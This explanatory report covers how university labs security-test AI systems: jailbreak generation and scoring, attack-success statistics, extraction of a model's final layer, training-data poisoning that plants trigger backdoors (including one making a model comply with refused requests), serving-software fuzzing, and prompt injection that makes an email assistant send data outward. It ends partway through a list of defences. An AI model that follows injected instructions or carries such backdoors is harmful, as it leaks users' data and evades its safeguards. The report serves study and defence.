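# University security research on AI systems: vulnerability testing, forensic examination and their effect on deployment

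## What does a university security lab do with an AI system?

University security research on AI systems is a branch of computer science. Researchers attack AI systems to find weaknesses, measure how much these systems help people attack others, and reconstruct what a system did after something has gone wrong. In this report, "university lab" also covers research groups at publicly funded research centres. Companies, government institutes and non-profit organisations do similar work, often as co-authors with university labs, so it helps to know who held the model, who funded the work and who decided what to publish.

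Most of the work consists of security assessments, which are planned tests of whether an attacker could make a system break its rules, leak data or cause harm. Forensic examination is a smaller, newer field. It begins after an incident (a real event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation) and uses preserved evidence to reconstruct what the system did and why. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), of the University of Guelph in Canada and Aalborg University in Denmark, judge the field's methods and tools immature given the stakes.

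### The parts of an AI system

A manager might ask an email assistant to summarise the new messages and reply to the routine ones. The assistant is built around a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece from patterns in its training data, the very large body of writing it learned from. Serving software runs the model and handles many users' requests at once. The manager's mailbox acts as the retrieval store, a collection of documents from which the system fetches passages to give the model, and a search program called the retriever picks the messages that fit the request. The assistant also has a tool, in this case a function for sending mail. The model cannot send mail itself, so it writes an address and some content in an agreed format, and ordinary code does the sending. An agent is a model connected to tools, memory and a control loop so that it can act as well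 as answer.

The system is vulnerable because the model receives the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request and the fetched messages as one run of text. Anyone who can write to the manager can therefore put words in front of the model. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material the model reads, which the model then follows as if its user had given them.

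Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, built a simulated assistant of this kind and invited the public to attack it. Most of the organisers worked at Microsoft, and other contributors came from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany and ISTA, a research institute in Austria. In June 2025, after the contest had ended, Microsoft acknowledged an email-based injection flaw in one of its own products. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security firm Barracuda had found real phishing messages written to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people reading them.

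### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Before testing anything, a lab writes down its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attackers' goals into making a system unavailable, making it produce wrong results and extracting private information. For systems that generate text, it adds misuse of the system's abilities.

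For the email assistant, a threat model close to the hardest level of the LLMail-Inject contest would run like this:

- The attacker wants the assistant to send a quarterly profit forecast, which sits in somebody else's message, to an outside address.
- The attacker can send the manager ordinary email, with any subject and body and as often as needed, but cannot touch the model, the software or the rest of the mailbox.
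- The attacker knows from public sources how such assistants and their defences work, and roughly what a command to the mail tool looks like. The attacker does not know the developer's standing instructions or the tool's exact name, and never sees the assistant's output.
- The attack succeeds only if the retriever picks the malicious message, the defences miss it, and the tool runs with the right address and the right figure.

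*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes a similar attacker, who can only send email but can refine the message by watching how the system responds. Participants in the contest got more feedback than most real mailboxes would give, since they learned after each try which of the steps had worked.

Changing one assumption about the attacker changes the study. If the manager is the attacker, the natural test is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse. If the attacker can reach the data a model learns from, the lab tests for data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in that data.

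The definition of success matters just as much. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. Of the 208,095 distinct prompts the contest collected, about 29,000 triggered the mail tool, but only about 3,000 of those also evaded the defences. The success rate is therefore roughly 14% if the goal is to fool the model, or 1.4% if the goal is to beat the whole system.

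### Three levels of access

What a lab can test also depends on how much of the system it can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels. White-box access means having the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, as the company that made the model normally does. Grey-box access means having the logs and settings of a deployment but not the model's internals, which is the usual position of a firm that runs an email assistant on somebody else's model. Black-box access gives an investigator only inputs and outputs.

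Other papers define these terms differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines grey-box access as a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and classes access to training data separately as "outside-the-box" access. Vassilev and colleagues use the terms for what an attacker knows, so two papers that both report a "grey-box" result may describe quite different situations.

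Testers can do much more with a model's weights than with its inputs and outputs alone. With inputs and outputs, they can run prepared questions, write attacks by hand or search by trial and error. With the weights, they can also compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to calculate attacks. They can also train the model further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading or modifying its source code.

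A university usually has black-box access to commercial models. With open-weight models, which anyone can download, it has the weights but often not the training data, so its access is only partly white-box. It can also get a grey-box view by building its own email assistant around another developer's model and keeping the logs. Casper and colleagues note that most academic evaluation historically used models with open parameters, data and methods. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access to the leading commercial systems remains at the developer's discretion, and many outside organisations work through public interfaces or during short windows before a release. Labs therefore often study the inside of one model and hope that their findings apply to another they can only query.

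### Four jobs

Testing the model means checking whether the model itself fails under attack, regardless of the software around it. Haohan Wang and Haibo Jin do this at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign by developing jailbreaks. The university's *Illinois information sciences researchers develop AI safety testing methods* describes their papers, a test suite called JAMBench that covers hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and two countermeasures that cut the jailbreaks' success rate to zero. The researchers tested those countermeasures against their own attacks, which is an easier test than facing someone else's. JAMBench targets the filters that screen a model's answers as well as the model, so this work overlaps with the next job.

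When researchers test the system around the model, they check whether an outsider can make the whole system misbehave. A model that ignored every injected instruction could still run on serving software that leaked one customer's mail to another, while a model that follows injected instructions may do little damage if the mail tool requires the manager to confirm each message. This testing tends to produce a flaw report for the developer. A flaw is any condition that lets an AI system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has occurred. The work can also produce reusable tools. Abdelnabi and colleagues, for example, released their contest platform, the defences and all the attacks.

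The third job is measuring misuse, which does not require breaking the system. Suppose a fraudster uses the email assistant to write fluent letters. The lab measures how much more the fraudster can do with the assistant than without it. This requires a baseline, such as the same task done with a search engine and no AI. The lab usually produces a paper, sometimes with a set of tasks that others can use to test later models. A finding of little or no difference is also a result.

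An incident investigation starts after the forecast has left the company. The investigator has to work out whether the cause was an injected email, a corrupted entry in the retrieval store, poisoned training data, a model update or a poorly secured mail tool. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish this work from testing by its timing and standard of proof. It produces an evidence report whose findings must withstand a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute, so their process model covers both the preservation and the analysis of evidence.

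### How universities compare with other testers

Developers employ red teams to simulate attacks on their own products. Governments run institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research evaluate models, often before release, and security firms sell testing and protection. The table shows typical positions, and every row has many exceptions.

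| Tester | Access | Independence | Speed | Money | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University lab | Black-box to commercial models, weights of open ones | No product to defend, though some rely on company credits or grants | Months or longer | Research grants, student labour | High, unless an access agreement limits it |
| Company red team | Widest, including unreleased models | Low: it tests its employer's product | Tied to the release date | Company budget | The company decides |
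| Government institute | Often deeper, and before release | Separate from developers, but answers to a government | Hours to weeks | Public budget | Publishes some results, shares others with developers |
| Non-profit evaluator | Mostly black-box, with deeper pilots | Separate, but often needs an invitation | Days to weeks before a release | Donations, sometimes fees | Contracts may restrict it |
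| Security firm | Clients' systems and traffic | Depends on who the client is | Fast, follows live attacks | Fees and sales | High for its own findings, with a commercial interest in attention |

Early access and a dedicated staff help government institutes find weaknesses in AI systems. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team passes its results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

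*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that the developer controls the terms of such access whether it only admits outside evaluators or also pays them. Its authors belong to evaluation organisations and have a stake in the matter, but reporting on recent negotiations is consistent with their argument. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. OpenAI replied that it redacts confidential information and does not seek approval over whole reports.

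A university lab that tests a product on public sale can skip this negotiation. But it typically gets access after the model's release, through the same metered service as any other customer, and the developer can close its account (access and legal protection are a separate dispute). Cost is a growing problem for everyone outside the companies. Testers told Axios that larger security benchmarks were becoming too expensive to run (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

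Universities are not automatically independent evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Oxford, the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and the Centre for AI Security and Access, sets three requirements for independence: freedom to judge and report without undue influence, the practical means to run and repeat tests, and institutions that last long enough to keep testing. In the twelve African evaluation projects the study examined, local researchers often supplied data, languages and task design while outside institutions controlled the computing and the rules. Projects that designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure were at most partially independent. A university anywhere is in a similar position if its researchers can speak freely but rely on borrowed computing time.

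### Some labs, and where the work came from

In North America, New York University is known for early work on backdoors, the University of Illinois for jailbreaks and the University of Guelph's Cyber Science Lab for forensics. The spring seminar at UMass Amherst (2025) gives a cross-section of the field. Speakers from Northeastern University covered privacy auditing and how planted bias spreads from one model to another. Speakers from ETH Zurich covered jailbreaks hidden in images and systems designed to resist prompt injection, and Carnegie Mellon's Andy Zou spoke on attacking deployed agents. Six of the twelve named speakers came from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. In China, Zhejiang University became known in 2017 for DolphinAttack, which controlled voice assistants through commands pitched too high for people to hear.

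Academics were breaking the security of products already on sale well before chatbots existed. In 2010 Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego, reported in *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* that once connected to a car's internal network they could stop its engine and disable its brakes. The following year the same groups took control from a distance, through Bluetooth and the car's cellular connection among other routes, which answered the fair objection that somebody already inside the car could simply cut the brake lines. Attacks on machine learning had also begun by then. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

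Interest grew with deep learning. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues, at Google, New York University and elsewhere, described adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described an attack during training instead. In its scenario, a customer hires an outside company to train a model and accepts it only if it scores well on images the customer has kept private. The dishonest trainer adds copies of training pictures that carry a small sticker and a false label. This gives the model a backdoor, hidden behaviour that it shows only when the chosen trigger appears. With a yellow square as the trigger, a road-sign detector averaged 89.3% on ordinary images, against 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor, so it would probably have passed the customer's check. But it read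 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. The researchers then stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. Retraining the model for Swedish signs did not remove the backdoor. The retrained model's accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the sticker.

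## How do labs test a model for weaknesses?

To test a model for jailbreaks, a lab defines a threat model, chooses forbidden goals and generates attacks. It then judges the model's answers, computes the attack success rate and repeats the test on other models. Tests for model theft and data poisoning follow a similar order, but the attacker wants something other than a forbidden answer.

### One jailbreak test from start to finish

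*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026), from the University of Oulu in Finland, presents open-source software that automates most of these steps. To demonstrate it, the researchers tested nine open-weight models with Red Queen, a jailbreak that Jiang and colleagues had published earlier. In this attack, an ordinary user who sees only the model's replies wants instructions for a crime. The user claims to suspect somebody else of planning the crime and asks, over several messages, for help in preventing it. The Oulu team used 25 of the 560 published versions, covering offences such as insurance fraud and drug smuggling that an assistant in any product should refuse to explain.

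A fixed script often fails in such a test because the model's replies vary, so the next message may not fit the conversation. The team therefore ran every attack twice, once from the script and once with a small language model rewriting each message after the first to fit the previous reply. The same small model, with a different prompt, then judged whether the final answer contained harmful instructions. With rewriting, it counted the fewest successes against Qwen 3.5 35B (2 out of 25) and the most against Ministral 3 14B (21 out of 25).

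The researchers also read the conversations themselves and counted 108 successes among the 225 rewritten attacks, compared with 19 among the 225 scripted ones. The automated judge had counted 60 successes among the scripted attacks, which would have made the benefit of rewriting look much smaller.

Twenty-five attacks per model is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen 3.5 runs from 2% to 25%, and the interval for Nemotron 3 Super, with three successes, runs from 4% to 30%, so the test cannot show which of the two is safer. It does distinguish both from Ministral 3, whose interval starts at 65%. The experiment ran on two graphics processors with 16 gigabytes of memory each, which most computer science departments can afford.

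### Choosing the forbidden goals

A forbidden goal is a request that the model should refuse. AdvBench, a widely used list from 2023, contains 500 harmful instructions. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, chose not to use it after finding repeated items and requests that made no sense, such as asking a text model for a video. The researchers, from the University of Stuttgart and the ELLIS Alicante institute in Spain, generated 70 new requests with a language model and checked them by hand.

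Haohan Wang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign doubts that people really ask models how to make a bomb, a request researchers like to test. He would rather see tests with questions about suicide or manipulating a romantic partner, which he considers more likely and more serious.

Results from Italy give his argument some support. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three of Anthropic's Claude models with 7,826 goals in ten categories. Franco heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin. One of his attacks, which rewords a request using persuasion techniques, succeeded on 7.6% of all goals against Claude Fable 5.1 but on 45.6% of those about psychological manipulation, which shows that an overall average can hide a weakness in one category.

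### Generating the attacks

People wrote most of the early chatbot jailbreaks by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the work. Their team came from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety (a non-profit), Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI. Their attack leaves the forbidden request unchanged and adds a suffix of 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The search looks for a suffix that makes the model open its answer by agreeing, because a model that has begun to agree tends to carry on. In symbols, it minimises

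L = −log P(agreeing opening | request + suffix).

The program starts from an arbitrary suffix and uses gradients to find single-token swaps likely to reduce L. It tries a batch of them, keeps the best one and repeats, in this case for 500 steps.

Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so the team ran the search on open models, mainly Vicuna, and optimised each suffix over 25 requests at once. They then tested the suffixes with 388 requests on commercial models that they could only query. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests, GPT-4 with 8% and Claude 2 with none. When the team tried several suffixes on each request and counted a success if any of them worked, the rates were 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for PaLM-2, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. The best single short suffix reached only 47.4% on GPT-3.5. The researchers suspected that the suffixes worked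 on the GPT models partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which would make the models similar.

Those models are several generations old, and how well an attack transfers between models varies widely. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of published attacks, tested prompts made for four models on three others. The attack that transferred best had an average success rate of about 43%.

Suffixes of this kind look like gibberish, and filters that flag improbable text catch them easily. Many later attacks use readable language. Wang's group at Illinois, for example, turned a 13-word request for help with hacking into 194 words of dense academic prose. In other attacks, a second language model reads the target's refusal, rewrites the request and tries again, so nobody has to supervise the attempts.

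### Judging the answers

The simplest check searches each answer for stock phrases of refusal and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the standard approach and also presents a second method, in which another language model grades the answer for harm. The choice of method can affect the measured success rate more than the attack does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers asked the same forbidden questions many times. The phrase check gave a success rate of 100%, a model grading the same answers gave 50%, and the researchers' own informal reading gave 42%.

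Labs now tend to use stricter criteria for counting an answer as a success. Hagendorff and colleagues had three models score each answer from 0 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success, meaning the guidance was detailed enough for a layperson to follow. Franco sent every apparent success to five models from five developers and kept those that at least four judged harmful. For one attack on Claude Opus 4.8, only 15.5% of the apparent successes met this standard.

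Jailbreaks, the tricks that get past a model's refusals, may also confuse the model and make its harmful answers useless. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measures this effect by applying 28 jailbreaks to benchmark questions with known answers. When Claude Opus 4.6 could reason at length before answering, it lost about five percentage points or less on four of the five benchmarks and 24 points on the other. More capable models generally lost less, so this accidental protection is shrinking.

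### Why repeated attempts matter

Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that all of k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500. A short program can easily make 500 attempts, so a test that tries each goal once can badly understate the risk.

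The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If a lab sends the same prompt 100 times to a model that always picks the most probable word, it gets the same answer each time and has in effect made one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many different answers the model gave.

The formula also assumes a single value of p, although some goals are much easier to reach than others. Suppose a lab tests 100 goals and finds an average success rate of 1%. If every goal has a 1% chance, 100 attempts at each will reach about 63 of them. If one goal always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each will reach only that one goal. Using the average in the formula can greatly overstate the risk. Franco's results may reflect a mix of easy and hard goals, since most successes came in the first one or two rounds of rewriting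 and further rounds added little.

It is safer to do the sum for each goal separately and then average. If a lab has stored M attempts at a goal, of which b worked, the chance that a random k of them include at least one success is exactly

1 − C(M − b, k) / C(M, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 100 stored attempts and two successes, a random ten include a success about 19% of the time.

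A measured success rate covers only as many attempts as the lab has made. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) from the University of Rochester and Microsoft Research estimate what a more persistent attacker could do. They fit a standard curve (a beta distribution) to the values of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, across the goals. The share of goals still unreached after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small if many goals are nearly impossible to reach. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

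They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes a request's spelling and layout did worse than a more sophisticated one on the first try, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

Some researchers count a goal as reached only if every attempt succeeds, as in *The Great Pretender* (2026). If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability p^k. When p is one half, five attempts give a success rate of 3% by this count and 97% by the usual one, which requires only one success. The usual count suits an attacker who needs a single answer, while the stricter one shows whether an attack works reliably. A success rate means little unless the researchers also state how many attempts they made and how they combined the results.

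### Results on commercial models

Hagendorff and colleagues used four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to attack nine other models in ten-turn conversations. Their headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got the worst possible score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. The figures for individual targets are more useful: 90% for DeepSeek-V3, 61% for GPT-4o and 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, no model got the worst score on more than 4.3% of them, so the conversations clearly made the difference. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests against at least one target and Qwen3 235B on 13%, partly because Qwen3 often revealed its strategy in its messages.

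Franco's tests cover newer models. The table gives the share of attempts that his judges confirmed as successful.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: an attacker model tries several rewordings and develops the promising ones | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion: one rewording, with no feedback from the target | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
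| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Fixed disguises have almost stopped working on these models, but attacks that adapt to the target's replies still get through. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst, but Franco tested it with a newer attacker model, which may explain part of the difference. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in the tree search, but it replied to only 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, the attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

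The non-profit FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five fields. Four of the fields concern weapons and explosives, and the fifth concerns cyberattacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks from 67 publicly known or home-made components. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. When experts chose the combinations, 385 out of 500 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. None worked on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

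This is compatible with Franco's 5% for Fable 5, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies and set a much higher standard for success, since a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in a field. They also tested only the fields where they believe developers have invested most in safeguards. Their result shows that a developer can stop the common fixed attacks, and that some developers had not done so by July 2026. The team points out that the result does not show that the two models with a clean record are secure.

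### Stealing part of a model

Companies often keep even the size of their models secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a paying customer could use a model's outputs to work out part of what the company had hidden. The team came from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, the University of Washington, OpenAI and McGill University.

A language model chooses its next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. It first condenses the text so far into a hidden state h, a list of d numbers. It then multiplies h by a matrix W to get the list of scores:

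z = Wh.

If the vocabulary has V tokens, W has V rows and d columns, and z contains V scores. The hidden state is much shorter than the list of scores. In Meta's first LLaMA models, d is between 4,096 and 8,192, while V is 32,000.

Multiplying out gives z = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_d w_d, where w₁ to w_d are the columns of W. The output is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns for every prompt. The output has V entries but can vary in only d independent directions.

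Suppose the attacker sends n different prompts and stacks the outputs side by side in a matrix Q. Then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n hidden states. The rank of Q is the largest number of its columns that one can pick without any of them being a mixture of the others. It cannot exceed d, because W has only d columns. With enough varied prompts, H has rank d, and so does Q. This assumes that no column of W is a mixture of the others, which is very likely in a trained model.

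A toy model with V = 4 and d = 2 shows how this works. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The attacker sees only the last column of this table:

| Prompt | Hidden state h | Scores z |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 5) |
| D | (0, 5) | (0, 5, 5, −5) |

The scores for C are twice those for A plus those for B, and the scores for D are three times those for A minus those for B. Only the first two outputs are linearly independent, so the rank is 2. The attacker has learned that d = 2 without seeing W or any hidden state.

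Real outputs contain rounding errors, which make every column look slightly new. The team therefore computed singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where these values suddenly drop. On the open model Pythia 1.4B, where d is 2,048, they got 2,047. On GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of the official 768, and a closer look showed that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

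The attacker can use the same data to recover W, but only up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix. Doubling every number in W and halving every hidden state would leave the scores unchanged, as would more complicated changes that cancel out, so the attacker cannot tell which version of W the company uses.

Commercial services showed customers the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but let them raise or lower the score of any token. By adjusting these scores, the team could reveal the probabilities of one group of tokens after another and rebuild the full list of scores.

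With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models. Finding d cost about $1 for ada, where d is 1,024, and about $2 for babbage, where it is 2,048. Recovering the whole matrix cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. For one version of GPT-3.5, they found d for about $200 and estimated that the matrix would cost $2,000, but did not extract it. OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were right and asked the team not to publish the sizes for the GPT-3.5 models.

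OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The team had suggested, among other fixes, banning the use of both features in the same request, since the attack costs about ten times as much without the combination. Removing score adjustment altogether would be simpler, but customers use it for legitimate purposes, such as keeping a model's answers to a fixed format.

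The attack recovers only the last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers and no immediate practical harm from exposing the last one. But the attack showed that a company can leak exact internal details through features that look harmless. Later theoretical work, including *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), studies when an attacker could copy a whole model of a simpler kind using only queries.

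### Poisoning the training data

Poisoning happens before a model is finished, so researchers have to train models themselves to study it, which is expensive. The largest study so far, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), was a joint effort by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich. Javier Rando, affiliated with both Anthropic and ETH Zurich, ran the main experiments.

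The attacker in this study can slip a fixed number of documents into the training data, for example by publishing them on websites that a developer will copy. Earlier studies assumed the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models learn from more text, so under that assumption an attacker would need more documents to attack them. The team tested whether the attack's success depends on the percentage of documents or the number.

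The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set of training data and trained every version three times with different random starting points, making 72 models in all.

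The researchers planted a simple backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's writing with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

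The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack required no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

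Smaller experiments had similar results. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team poisoned the later stage of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The trigger then made the model comply with requests it would otherwise have refused. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

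If the result holds more widely, poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because larger models train on more text, which gives an attacker more places to plant the same few hundred documents. But the main experiments tested a single, fairly harmless behaviour, and more complicated ones may need more documents. Thirteen billion parameters is also small by current standards, and the team stopped short of the safety training that commercial models go through before release. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Earlier studies disagree on whether backdoors survive safety training, and Souly and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated an attack that works from start to finish.

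## How do labs test the software and agents built around a model?

A product can be insecure even if the model inside it behaves well. Questioning the model one prompt at a time does not reveal weaknesses in the software around it, so labs use other methods to test whole systems.

### Fuzzing the serving software

Fuzzing is a standard way to find faults in software. A fuzzer generates many inputs, runs the software on them and looks for misbehaviour. It then alters the inputs that caused something unusual and tries those too. Conventional fuzzers mostly send malformed data and look for crashes.

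The software that serves a model to users can fail even when the data it receives is well formed. To save computing power, it processes many users' requests in batches. It also caches intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so requests with the same opening can share them. A fault in this sharing may appear only when particular requests overlap, and the server may keep running without reporting an error.

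*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a tool that looks for such faults. The team, from the University of Maryland and New York University, tested vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source servers. The work began as a class project, according to the University of Maryland's own account, *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026).

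GRIEF tests a server with timetables that set out when several clients send a request, cancel it or disconnect, and which clients use the same prompt. It changes the timings, adds or removes events and splices timetables together. It monitors response times, memory use and cache activity, and keeps the timetables that put the server under unusual strain.

A changed answer does not prove that the server is at fault, because tiny rounding differences can tip a model from one word to another. GRIEF therefore replays each suspicious case under controlled conditions, with the model always picking the most probable token. If the answer comes out the same, GRIEF drops the case. Otherwise it finds the first token that differs and computes

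Δ = L(replayed token) − L(original token),

where L is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token in the replay. If Δ is small and the original token is still among the top candidates, the two tokens were nearly tied and GRIEF dismisses the difference. If Δ is large, the model was unlikely to have produced the original token from that prompt alone, which points to interference by the server.

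Zhao and colleagues reported 15 flaws in May 2026, although their breakdown by type adds up to 13, and Brachfeld reported 16 in July. Both said the servers' developers had confirmed ten. The number listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws, rose from two in May to four in July.

The developers confirmed all seven flaws that let one request corrupt the answer to another, two of the four that let one user slow down others, and one of the two that stopped the server.

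To see what corruption looks like to a user, the researchers gave a model maths problems with known answers. They ran each problem ten times under each of three conditions: alone, next to an ordinary request, and next to a request that triggered one of the flaws. One problem asked for the sum of 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model answered 87 when the problem ran alone and 63 in all ten trials with the trigger. It had left out the first 24 but explained its working as fluently as before, so a user would probably have blamed the model.

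When the researchers replaced the triggering request's text with something unrelated, the wrong answers did not change. An attacker could therefore spoil answers this way but not choose their content. Brachfeld writes that in some cases one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. The May paper concludes more cautiously that the flaw in this experiment did not behave like a direct leak of text.

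Before the slowdown, eight ordinary clients normally waited about 12 milliseconds for the first token of an answer. The researchers then added one client that kept sending a valid request, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the ordinary requests got any output, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no errors and recovered as soon as the extra client stopped.

GRIEF, a testing tool, found a crash in SGLang, which is software for running language models, after about two minutes of testing. A timetable of 53 events triggers the crash, although the server accepts every request in the timetable when that request is sent alone. Replaying the timetable crashes a fresh server in about ten seconds. Without it, developers would struggle to find the cause, because the server's logs look normal until just before the crash.

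Zhao and colleagues tested only servers they ran themselves, reported the flaws to the two projects and withheld the exact triggers. They do not report which flaws the developers have since fixed. They ran the main search for eight hours on each server, so they may have missed other flaws. The danger to a real service depends on how its operator shares servers among customers and limits their requests.

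### Following an injected instruction

Developers can fix faults in serving software one at a time, but prompt injection is harder to fix because it exploits the way a model processes its input.

A lab can show this with a harmless test on the email assistant. A tester sends the manager a message about Friday's lunch and adds a sentence asking for the menu to go to a second address, which the tester also owns. The manager asks the assistant to summarise the new mail and reply to routine messages. The injection then has to get through four steps, and a defence can stop it at any of them:

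1. The assistant reads the message. A detector, usually a small model trained to recognise injections, could scan the text here and halt the run.
2. The model mistakes the tester's sentence for part of the manager's request. Training can make this less likely. A cheaper option is to put markers around fetched text and tell the model to ignore instructions inside them, or to repeat the manager's request after each message.
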